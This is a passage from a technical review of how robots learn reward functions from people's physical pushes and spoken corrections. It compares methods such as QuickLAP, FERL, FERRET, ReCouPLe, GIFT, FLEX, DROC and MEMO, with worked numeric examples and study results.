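| Clarified by the language model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
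| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

When an instruction is ambiguous, the model mostly errs on the side of marking too many numbers as relevant. Clarifying the instruction removes many of the unnecessary marks, but the model then misses a few more relevant numbers. An unnecessary mark means the robot needs more demonstrations to learn that the number is irrelevant. A missing mark is worse, because the penalty then discourages the robot from learning what the person asked for.

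On preferences that the robot had not trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions chose the better of two trajectories 21.4% more often than a model with ambiguous instructions and no masks. That figure combines the effects of clarification and masking. Hwang and colleagues also tested Masked IRL on a real arm with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. With masks from the language model, its regret was 44.8% lower than the regret of the model without masks. Because this test used the models from the experiments with clear instructions, it measured the effect of the masks and not how well the method handles vague language.

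### Can the robot trust the stated confidence?

QuickLAP's protection against vague words depends on the language model's confidence being *calibrated*, meaning that its proposed shifts are about as accurate as its confidence indicates. The update also assumes that the shifts are right on average. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test these assumptions.

An overconfident model could do more harm than having no language at all. Suppose the owner says "Stay away!" and means "away from me", but the language model marks only the laptop and proposes a shift of 2. The push increased the distance from both by 0.5. With Λ = 1 for marked features, k = 1 and the precision of a million for unmarked ones, the results depend heavily on the stated confidence:

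| What the robot learns from | Change in laptop weight | Change in owner weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push and words, confidence 0.25 | 0.65 | almost 0 |
| Push and words, confidence 0.90 | 1.98 | almost 0 |

The robot that ignores the words learns half of the right lesson. The other two robots learn only the wrong lesson, and the overconfident one learns it about three times as strongly. Low confidence solves only part of the problem, because the relevance marks are a separate answer with no confidence attached.

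Later corrections may be slow to repair the damage. Unlike the Kalman filter described earlier, QuickLAP starts each correction with the same precision for every marked feature. One confident misreading can therefore undo what the robot learned from several good corrections, even after a long period of consistent teaching.

The update may also count the same evidence twice. The language model receives the feature changes before it proposes a shift, and the update then adds the push as though it were independent of that shift. If a clumsy push tilts the cup and the model treats the tilt as intended, the mistake enters the update through both the proposed shift and the push.

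Researchers could test this directly by collecting sentences from people whose true weights they know, grouping the proposed shifts by stated confidence, and measuring the actual errors in each group. With k = 1, shifts with a confidence of 0.76 have a variance of 0.1, so they should typically miss by about 0.3, its square root. If they typically missed by 1, the variance should be 1, and the update in the clear-words case should shrink from 1.86 to 1.25. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest a similar check in which researchers deliberately alter the confidence values and see how much the results change.

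The existing evidence is indirect. QuickLAP's advantage over words alone with non-experts suggests that confidence did fall when the words were unclear, but it doesn't show that confidence fell by the right amount. The clarification results from Hwang and colleagues are less reassuring. Their language model could return two interpretations but averaged only 1.12, although nearly a quarter of its answers contained no correct interpretation. This model was different from QuickLAP's and answered a different kind of question, and its instructions asked for a second interpretation mainly when a path avoided two objects. Still, a model that gives only one interpretation so often, and is wrong that often, does not estimate its own uncertainty well.

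Another option is to give the language model a smaller task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses spoken corrections only to decide which features belong in the reward function and learns the features' weights from demonstrations. The model doesn't have to estimate how large a shift "Stay away!" implies, but it can still pick the wrong feature.

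### Phrases such as "a bit slower"

Many spoken corrections, such as "slower", "higher" or "farther from the stove", compare the desired motion with what the robot just did. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to learn from such phrases without a list of named features. Each training example pairs two trajectories with a phrase describing how the second differs from the first. The phrase doesn't have to express a preference, so "move faster" is a correct label for a faster second trajectory even if nobody wants the robot to speed up.

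From these examples, one neural network learns to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model learns to turn each phrase into a list of the same length, ψ. Training increases the value of

1 / (1 + exp(−ψ·(φ_B − φ_A)))

for phrases that correctly describe the change from trajectory A to trajectory B. The phrase then works like an arrow that points from A towards B. On trajectories and phrases held back from training, the arrow pointed the right way 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another. Guessing would give 50%, so the robot still reversed the meaning of about one phrase in six.

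When a person watches a trajectory and says "farther from the stove", the robot adds the arrow to the trajectory's numbers. The result represents an imaginary trajectory that is like the original but farther from the stove. The robot then trains its reward function on two kinds of comparison:

- The imaginary trajectory is better than the one the person watched.
- It is also better than the trajectories that other phrases would have produced, because the person could have said "slower" but chose to mention the stove.

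If "farther" and "slower" each improve its own feature by one unit, the first comparison suggests only that the weight on distance is positive. The second suggests that distance matters more than slowness. That second conclusion is a strong one to draw from a single sentence, and it fails if people mention whatever is easiest to put into words. In simulation, however, using both comparisons worked better than using either one alone.

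The method barely distinguishes "a bit slower" from "much slower", because training keeps the vector for every phrase close to a length of 1. Training also keeps the vector for each trajectory within a distance of 1 from zero, so any phrase represents a change about as large as the radius of the whole space. This may not matter much when the robot is learning a reward, since it mainly needs to learn whether slower is better. It matters more when the robot uses the phrase to choose its next motion. Yang and colleagues score each candidate by how far it moves along the phrase's vector, adjusted for the length of the candidate's own vector. Among candidates with vectors of similar length, the robot therefore responds to "a bit slower" by choosing the one that moves farthest towards "slow".

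QuickLAP could represent "a bit" as a small shift with high confidence. With Λ = 1, σ² = 0.1, a proposed shift of 0.3 and a push that changed the feature by 0.5, the weight would rise by 0.32. That is less than it would rise from the push alone, so the words would correctly reduce the effect of a heavy push. But none of the phrases that Abi Nader and colleagues list for their simulations included a word of degree, so it's unclear whether a language model would propose suitable shifts.

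Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Participants gave feedback both by choosing between two trajectories and by typing a comment about one. Commenting took 11.3% less time per trajectory or pair, including the typing, and participants rated it 23.9% higher on average. Nine participants found commenting time-efficient, compared with one for choosing between pairs, although more people found choosing between pairs convenient. The robot only had to pick from 32 recorded trajectories, which is much easier than planning a new motion.

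In the same study, participants used comments to improve a single trajectory step by step. This method ignores earlier comments, so a robot that has just slowed down may speed up again when someone asks it to avoid the pan. In simulation, the method improved the motion but never reached the best available trajectory. Yang and colleagues suspect that it got stuck alternating between good ones. Learning a reward function avoids this by using all the comments so far.

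*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by letting the robot choose which trajectory to show. The robot looks for one where it can't predict the person's comment but expects them to have a clear opinion. A trajectory that is both too fast and too close to the pan can be useful, because the comment reveals which fault bothers the person more. In another small study, ten participants gave this method scores 8.31% higher on average than random selection. The method suits a teaching session better than ordinary work, where the robot can't do a task badly just to get feedback.

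Both versions still need training examples that connect phrases to motions. For the spoon task, Yang and colleagues recorded 321 trajectories and used about 500 sentences, and they note that the model can interpret only comments about objects that appeared in that data. If someone puts a candle on the stove and says "farther from the candle", the robot can't translate the phrase into a change in its motion.

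## When the robot lacks the concept behind a correction

A robot that has no concept of a candle can't act on "farther from the candle". Pushing its arm away from the candle doesn't solve the problem, because any push also changes some features that the robot does measure. The robot then attributes the push to those features and learns a rule that the person never intended.

The cause is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the robot's assumptions about the person and the truth. Here the mismatch is in the *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions the robot can consider, because none of them includes a feature for candles.

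### A false rule about the table edge

Suppose the arm that carries the coffee has no laptop feature. It measures only the cup's closeness to the table edge, with a starting weight of 0, and the length of the path, with a starting weight of −1. The owner's true weights are −2 for closeness to the laptop and −1 for path length, and the owner doesn't care about the edge. These weights are invented. On day one, the laptop is in the middle of the table, and the owner pushes the cup from the direct path to one along the edge. By day two, someone has moved the laptop to the edge.

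| Day and path | Closeness to laptop (not measured) | Closeness to edge | Length | True reward | Robot's score before the push | Robot's score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one: direct | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Day one: along the edge | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| Day two: direct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Day two: along the edge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −2.5 | −0.70 | −0.21 |

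The push raises closeness to the edge by 0.5 and length by 0.2. With a step size of 1, the ordinary update changes the weights to 0.5 and −0.8. The robot now chooses the path along the edge, which looks like success on day one because the cup avoids the laptop. On day two, the same weights send the coffee over the laptop. Without the correction, the robot would have taken the direct path that day, so an accurate push made its behavior worse. Updating one weight at a time doesn't help, since closeness to the edge changed the most.

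If the owner then pushes the cup back to the direct path, the update reverses exactly and the weights return to 0 and −1. The robot has learned nothing from two sensible corrections, and the cycle starts again when the laptop returns to the middle of the table.

Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this either. If a robot assigns a probability to every reward function in its hypothesis space, those probabilities must add up to 100%, so it can find out which function fits best but not that all of them are wrong.

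### Estimating whether any known reward fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues address this problem by estimating β, the reliability parameter of the noisily rational model, instead of fixing it in advance. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every reward function the robot can represent, the estimate of β is low. A low estimate suggests that the robot's features can't explain the behaviour, so the robot learns less from it.

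For complete demonstrations, the robot calculates a probability for every combination of weights and β. The researchers used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. They gave all the vectors the same length because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

This calculation is too slow for an arm in motion, so for pushes the robot compares the person's force u with u*, the gentlest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

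β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose the robot has a feature only for the cup's height, with k = 2 and λ = 1. If the owner pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5, the smallest force with the same effect on height is 3 straight down. The squared magnitudes of these two forces differ by 0.25, so β is 4. If the owner pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3, most of the effort doesn't affect the cup's height, and β drops to 0.11.

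The robot then estimates p, the probability that its features explain the push. For this it needs examples of β from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The update becomes

w ← w + ηp[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)].

When p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and when p is 0, the robot ignores the push. With p = 0.1, the robot in the table-edge example would have weights of 0.05 and −0.98 and take the direct path on both days. The smaller update would prevent the accident on day two by protecting the robot from a false rule, but it wouldn't teach the robot the true one, so the cup would still pass over the laptop on day one.

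### What the confidence estimate detects

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues collected the example pushes by asking 12 people to correct a real seven-joint arm once per run while it followed a fixed path. Each person tried to change the cup's height, angle or distance from the person. The researchers then calculated β as though the robot had different sets of features, and found that β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features considerably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned the wrong things from them.

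Another 12 people took part in the main study, ten of them with a technical background. They corrected a cup that the robot carried too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. The results compare estimating β with fixing it:

| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference | Lower (p = 0.001) |
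| Total movement of the weights during learning | No significant difference | Less (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported having to undo fewer unintended changes. They did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising if it improved mainly by ignoring some of their pushes.

The method would probably fail in the table-edge example, though. The owner pushes the cup straight towards the edge, which is about the most efficient way to bring it closer. The difference between the squared forces is then close to zero, so β is high and the robot confidently learns the false rule.

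Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues found the same weakness with demonstrations. They asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, none of the robot's features fitted the demonstrations, and its confidence was low. From another, some participants' paths also happened to avoid the laptop. Because the robot had a laptop feature, it concluded with high confidence that they wanted to avoid it.

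The opposite error also occurs. When the researchers asked for a path close to the table, most people lowered the cup gradually. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once and stays there, so single demonstrations looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. A low β can therefore mean either that the robot is missing a feature or that it has the wrong model of how people move, and the method can't distinguish between them.

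Adding more features makes a missing concept harder to detect, because a longer list is more likely to include a feature that fits any single push. The robot then needs corrections from varied scenes before it can notice that no single rule explains them all. The two pushes in the table-edge example would provide that evidence only if the robot remembered the first when it received the second.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

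A robot that detects a poor fit can ask for help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot can name the feature it is unsure about because that feature is already on its list. If the feature is missing from the list, the robot has no name for it, so the person has to supply the concept.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let people do this with *feature traces*. When the estimated β for a push falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to move its arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand outward until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

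A trace shows only that the feature gets weaker along the way. It is not an example of good behaviour, since it starts in the worst possible place. A neural network learns to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1, using the noisily rational model with feature values in place of rewards.

Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one. The starting points of all traces should have roughly equal values, and so should the end points. A few traces therefore provide a lot of training data. In the researchers' experiments with an expert teacher, traces averaged 39 states. Ten traces of that length provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs whose values should be roughly equal.

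The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push that it couldn't explain. In the table-edge example, the push reduced closeness to the laptop by 0.6, more than it changed either of the other features. FERL updates only the feature that changed most, so the laptop's weight becomes −0.6 and the other weights stay at 0 and −1:

| Path | Score on day one | Score on day two |
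|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.98 | −0.56 |
| Along the edge | −0.82 | −1.24 |

The robot now chooses correctly on both days. But it first has to detect that it lacks a concept, and in this example the confidence estimate would probably not reveal the gap, so the owner might have to start the lesson.

### How well people can teach features

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first tested FERL with an expert who taught six features to a real robot arm. With enough traces, the learned features came close to the intended ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from the traces. The exception was the feature for passing between two objects, where the network learned only the general shape.

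Another experiment compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from complete demonstrations. In three tasks, both methods already had two features and needed to learn a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states than FERL's traces.

Twelve non-experts then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built from these features were also more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights, so this comparison tested the participants' features, not their ability to teach the whole task.

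All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a cup away may not know how to describe the reason as a feature that goes from strong to weak. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give comfort as an example of a concept that may be too abstract to teach this way. People may also find it tedious to trace a rule with a sharp boundary.

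A person can also name the missing feature aloud. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, a system that can add a feature in response to a spoken correction, and can also broaden a feature that is too specific or mask one that is irrelevant. The paper argues that a system that only adds features ends up with a list that is too detailed or too narrow, especially after several corrections.

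### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a well-made trace can be ambiguous, as in the test where Ngui and colleagues moved the arm away from both a laptop and a harmless cup. Their method, FERRET, lets the person change the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual version of the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so none of them can be why the motion became acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the cup can't be the reason either.

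The robot also needs a description of the scene that makes this information usable. FERRET's *relational model* lists each object's type, properties and position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop 30 centimetres to the left looks the same as moving the hand 30 centimetres to the right. The same small network scores each object, and the model combines the scores into a single feature value. The researchers also tested two versions of a *graph model*, which computes the relations between objects from their positions and shapes.

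| Model | Arm moves away from laptop and cup | Laptop moves, robot's path stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FERL's network | Doesn't single out the laptop | Doesn't single out the laptop |
| Graph models | Don't single out the laptop | Mark too wide an area to avoid |
| Relational model | Doesn't single out the laptop | Learns a feature close to the true one |

Only the combination of scene edits and the relational model solved the problem. The graph models did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They learned almost perfectly that a closed cup needed no detour. FERL's network treated both cups alike because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

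A person can also edit the scene to express a rule about two objects on the table, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", which they couldn't show by moving an empty arm. But if they move the laptop, the robot still can't tell whether the laptop matters because it is electronic or because it is fragile.

The evidence for FERRET is also preliminary. Ngui and colleagues made the scene edits themselves and entered each object's properties by hand. They leave a user study to future work, so nobody yet knows whether people would think to move the laptop when the robot's path bothers them.

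### Why raw data does not remove the problem

A designer could drop the feature list and train a neural network on everything the robot senses. The hypothesis space would then probably include the owner's rule, but also a vast number of false rules that fit the same corrections. The network can learn a *spurious correlation*, in which a property accompanies the preferred trajectories in the training data without being the reason for the preference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a learning program can confuse running right with getting the coin.

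FERL had this problem too. Its raw input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects and the rotation of the hand. Training on positions and rotations together was surprisingly difficult because of spurious correlations, so Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues reported results from training on only one or the other.

Collecting more comparisons may not help. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated tasks with 52,326 comparisons each. A formula generated the preferences, and the networks' input contained everything needed to work out the true reward. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that each learned reward favoured.

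| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse behaviour a higher score than the behaviour trained on the true reward. The error was therefore in the reward the network had learned, not in the search for high-scoring behaviour.

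In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost all the training examples. There, the distance between the spoon and the mouth shrinks together with the signed difference between their positions, and the network learned to reduce the signed difference instead of the distance. But a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth has a difference of −5, which is lower than 0, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The network was still highly accurate on new comparisons because they also came from motions in front of the face, so testing on them did not reveal the error.

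Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task, where the arm had learned to spin because high speed happened to correlate with high reward. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was relevant but the network had used it wrongly. A relevance mask would have the same limitation.

Tien and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't observe something important to the task. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, hiding the food reduced success from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

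On the itching task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched the itch, which supports teaching important features separately. Their results may overstate the danger of a flawed reward for a robot that chooses among a few sampled paths, because reinforcement learning had a million steps to find behaviour that the reward wrongly favoured.

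### Adding reasons to comparisons

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer motions that handled the larger of two cubes. They deliberately introduced a spurious correlation by keeping the larger cube the same colour throughout each task's training, then swapped the colours for the test. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison.

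ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a vector and the reason for a preference as a direction in the same space. It splits each trajectory's reward into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the preference and, in the strict version of the method, keeps the remainder equal for both trajectories. If colour falls into the remainder, it can no longer explain why one trajectory was better.

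The table shows accuracy at picking up the larger cube after the colour swap. All the models were trained on several tasks at once.

| Input and number of training tasks | Comparisons only | Comparisons with reasons (strict version) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured positions, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Measured positions, four tasks | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Camera images, two tasks | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Camera images, four tasks | 53.3% | 96.0% |

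Guessing would give 50%, so the model that scored 16.7% was mostly following the colour. With measured positions and two tasks, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the models without ReCouPLe, but raised ReCouPLe's accuracy on this task to 91.3%. ReCouPLe still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

The strict version assumes that the two trajectories differ only in ways that the reason covers. A push rarely meets that condition because of feature coupling. A looser version lets the trajectories differ in other ways, as long as the stated reason accounts for more of the preference than those other differences do. It outperformed the strict version in a test with varied reasons and misleading background colours, so it may suit real corrections better.

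All these tests took place in simulation, and a program generated the preferences and reasons from the true reward. An owner's "Stay away!" gives the robot much less information than "the cube is larger", and Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

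## Applying a correction to new objects and tasks

Even a robot with the right concept has to decide how widely to apply it. The *scope* of a rule is the set of objects, tasks and people to which the rule should apply. The owner's push around the laptop could teach any of these rules:

| Rule | Coffee passes a phone | Coffee passes a place mat | Water passes the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep this cup away from this laptop (too narrow) | Goes over the phone | Direct path | Goes over the laptop |
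| Keep drinks away from flat objects (too broad) | Detour | Needless detour | Detour |
| Keep liquids away from electronics (fits) | Detour | Direct path | Detour |

All three rules lead to the detour that the push produced, so the robot can't tell from the push which rule is right, just as it couldn't tell whether the push meant "avoid the laptop" or "avoid me". It has to rely on later corrections in other scenes or on prior knowledge, such as the fact that coffee ruins a phone but not a place mat. It also can't tell from the push whether the owner's partner, who uses the same table, wants the same detour.

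*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the problem of a correction's *reach*. A robot that interprets a correction too narrowly repeats its mistake in the next scene, while one that interprets it too broadly avoids motions the person would have accepted. The second error can be harder to discover. A robot that always steers around place mats won't learn that it could pass over them unless the owner says so, and the owner may not bother to mention a detour of a few centimetres.

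A rule that is too narrow can also go unnoticed. In an example from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a phone and a laptop overlap on the table. An arm that has learned only to avoid the laptop also stays clear of the phone, so the user approves. The rule's failure to cover the phone becomes apparent when someone removes the laptop and leaves the phone.

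### Matching new objects by intent

The hand-written object properties in the work of Jain and colleagues fixed the possible scopes in advance. More recent methods ask a language model to choose one. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward function unchanged and translate each new scene into objects that it already covers. They use GPT-4o in three steps:

1. The model compares trajectories the person prefers with reference trajectories from the same scenes, such as shortest paths. It receives both as feature values over time and proposes an intent, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".
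2. It turns the intent into a yes-or-no question about objects, which for the cup might be "Is this an electronic device?"
3. It matches each object in the new scene to a training object that plays the same role, or labels it a *distractor*, meaning that it is irrelevant.

Suppose the robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and the next table holds a phone and a place mat. GIFT should match the phone to the laptop and label the mat a distractor. The robot then scores a trajectory ξ as

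R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ)),

where f replaces the objects and leaves the arm's motion as it is. In effect, the robot plans as though the laptop lay where the phone is. It needs no retraining, but the phone also inherits the laptop's exact weight, even if the owner would accept a smaller detour around a phone.

Matching objects by intent can give very different results from matching them by appearance or name. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class should also pack modelling clay, even though a scrubbing brush looks more like a paintbrush and the word "toothbrush" sounds more like "paintbrush". If the intent were to set aside painting supplies, the clay would be irrelevant, as the scrubbing brush and toothbrush are.

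Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated arm on four tabletop tasks:

- Place a mug without carrying liquid near water-sensitive objects.
- Sweep paper items away from a spill.
- Pack a backpack with art supplies or, in another version, with reading material.
- Store valuables or, in another version, electronics in a drawer.

The test scenes included more than 50 objects that did not appear in the training scenes. The robot had to predict which of two trajectories the person would prefer. The tests compared GIFT with matching by image features, matching by text features, and the same language model without an inferred intent. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

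The language model without an intent is the most informative comparison because it has the same general knowledge. It missed many relevant objects, so the demonstrations added information beyond common sense. The image and text methods could not reduce false matches without missing more real ones, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose how similar two objects had to be for a match.

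On a real arm, GIFT also favoured the relevant unseen objects in two of the tasks. The system received the objects' names and descriptions in all these tests, so the results don't show what happens when a camera misidentifies an object. The method needs pairs of better and worse trajectories, which corrections also supply, but Amin and colleagues tested it only with demonstrations.

### Widening the feature itself

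FLEX, the feature-editing system introduced earlier, changes the robot's description of the task. After a correction such as "Don't spill on my laptop", a language model writes the intent in one or two sentences and checks each existing feature against it. It can replace "distance to the laptop" with "distance to electronic objects". The new feature is code that looks up objects by their listed properties, and its weight comes from demonstrations.

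The choice of property depends on the model's general knowledge. In the coffee scene, the laptop's listed properties include rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone's include lightweight, metal and electronic. A rule about metal objects would therefore fit both devices as well as a rule about electronic ones. To choose "electronic", the model needs to know that coffee can damage circuits.

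*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tests FLEX on five successive user comments, with different objects on the table each time. The user asks the robot to go near a bowl, then to protect the laptop, then to ignore the bowl. The user next approves of the path past the overlapping devices, and finally asks the robot to protect the phone. In simulation, FLEX learned the user's true reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The second correction mentions only the laptop, so the language model probably widened the rule before any phone appeared. If so, the rule's scope came from the model's prior knowledge, which happened to match the experimenters' choice.

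In a simpler test, on a grid with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, the robot had to extend "avoid the stove" to heat sources. FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best. Three alternatives scored between 0.59 and 0.72. One only added features, one only removed them from a long list, and one rewrote the whole list in a single request.

In 105 separate trials of each operation, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when widening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would cause at least one wrong edit.

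Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the systems that only added or only removed features. But the researchers chose the preferences in advance and showed participants the desired motion. The study therefore tests whether FLEX can recover a conventional rule from people's wording. It doesn't test whether people's own rules have the scope that a language model predicts.

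### Storing corrections as text and code

Other systems store corrections outside the reward function, as text that a language model reads before the next task. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called DROC. GPT-4 first decides whether a spoken correction concerns the plan, as in "You should open the drawer first", or the movement, as in "Move a little bit to the right". It then extracts whatever might help with similar tasks, saving plan corrections as constraints or preferences in words and movement corrections as values such as a grasp position or the distance to pull.

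For a new task, the model selects past tasks with a similar meaning, and the system then compares images of the objects. Comparing the images helps when two tasks have the same name but need different movements. For example, a drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grasp from one with a knob.

DROC can retrieve user preferences and the robot's physical limits for any task. In one test, the robot learned while putting away scissors that the user wanted stationery in the white drawer, and it could reuse this preference when clearing a table. New tasks involving preferences needed an average of 0.5 corrections, compared with 1 for a version that simply reused old plans. For common-sense rules, such as storing the same types of clothing together, the averages were 0 and 1.5. The tests were small, with three runs of each scenario, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves.

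MEMO, a successor to DROC, also stores code that has worked. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) call its database a *skillbook* in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*. When someone corrects the robot, a language model paraphrases the comment and files it under the action and objects involved, such as "open" and "toaster". When the robot completes a step, the model removes specific values, such as fixed positions, from the code and saves the result as a template.

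Later, the model groups related entries and condenses them. Fifty comments about opening different doors might become a few general instructions and a function that takes the handle's position and the door's size as inputs. The model uses successful code to decide which comments to discard when they conflict. To retrieve entries for a new step, the robot calculates

r = (λ₁·action similarity + λ₂·object similarity) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

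where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each similarity counts. It writes new code for the step, with the best matches as a reference.

To fill the skillbook, 20 people gave 224 pieces of feedback on 20 simulated tasks. Christie and colleagues then tested MEMO on five new tasks: placing an apple on a table, pouring from a can, closing a bottle, emptying a cabinet and putting food in an oven. The simulated robot received no feedback on these tasks, while the real one could receive up to five pieces per attempt.

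| System | Success in simulation | Success on a real arm | Pieces of feedback on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 78% | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without clustering | 42% | 84% | 2.20 |
| DROC with the same feedback | 28% or 40% | 60% | 2.76 |

Christie and colleagues report two simulation figures for DROC in different parts of their paper, but MEMO's success rate is far higher than either. With an empty skillbook, the success rate in simulation was about 30%.

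Clustering helped partly by removing entries that the robot would otherwise have retrieved by mistake. On the pouring task, it raised success from 40% to 100%. It affected success much less on the real arm, where the two rates were 88% and 84% (22 and 21 successes in 25 attempts). The clearer benefit there was that people had to give less feedback.

The new tasks were also close to the old ones, since the skillbook already held feedback on opening a bottle, emptying a fridge and putting food in a microwave. These results are good evidence that corrections can transfer between related physical skills, but they don't measure whether MEMO learns when a preference such as "keep liquids away from electronics" applies.

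Merging feedback from many people also suits skills better than preferences. A good way to open a door works for everyone, but if one person wants the cup within reach and another wants it far away, a shared summary would misrepresent at least one of them. A comment that conflicts with successful code may be a mistake or reflect a different preference. MEMO's entries record the action, the objects and the scene, but Christie and colleagues describe no way to limit an entry to the person whose feedback produced it.

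### Inspecting and undoing a rule

If the robot gets the scope wrong, the user needs to find the rule and change it. How easy this is depends on where the system keeps it:

| System | Where the rule is | What a user could read | How a user could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT | Reward weights, an intent and a list of object matches | The intent, and matches such as "phone to laptop" | Edit the intent or a match |
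| DROC | Text and numbers filed by task | A sentence about the drawer for stationery | Delete or rewrite the entry |
| MEMO | Condensed text and code templates | The text and, for a programmer, the code | Delete the entry, which may combine several people's comments |
| FLEX | Feature code and weights | Names such as "distance to electronics" | Say "ignore the bowl" |

Of these four, only the FLEX experiments had a user take back an earlier correction. The other routes are possible in principle but would need an interface. Deleting a MEMO entry also may not change the robot's next motion, because the language model writes new code each time and may produce the same behaviour without the entry.

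FLEX has no operation for narrowing a feature. If it widened "laptop" to "metal objects", the user would have to have the whole feature removed and then teach a new one. Even "ignore the bowl now" is ambiguous, since it could mean permanently or only while the bowl is next to the laptop.

A feature's readable name can also hide from the user what its code does. FLEX instructs the language model to average a feature over all matching objects. Suppose the feature is called "closeness to electronics" and the laptop is the only device on the table. If someone puts a phone at the far end, the average halves the penalty for carrying coffee over the laptop, unless new demonstrations raise the feature's weight.

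### When the usual interpretation is wrong

All four systems rely on a language model to infer what people normally want, which lets them generalise from very little data but makes unusual preferences hard to teach. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

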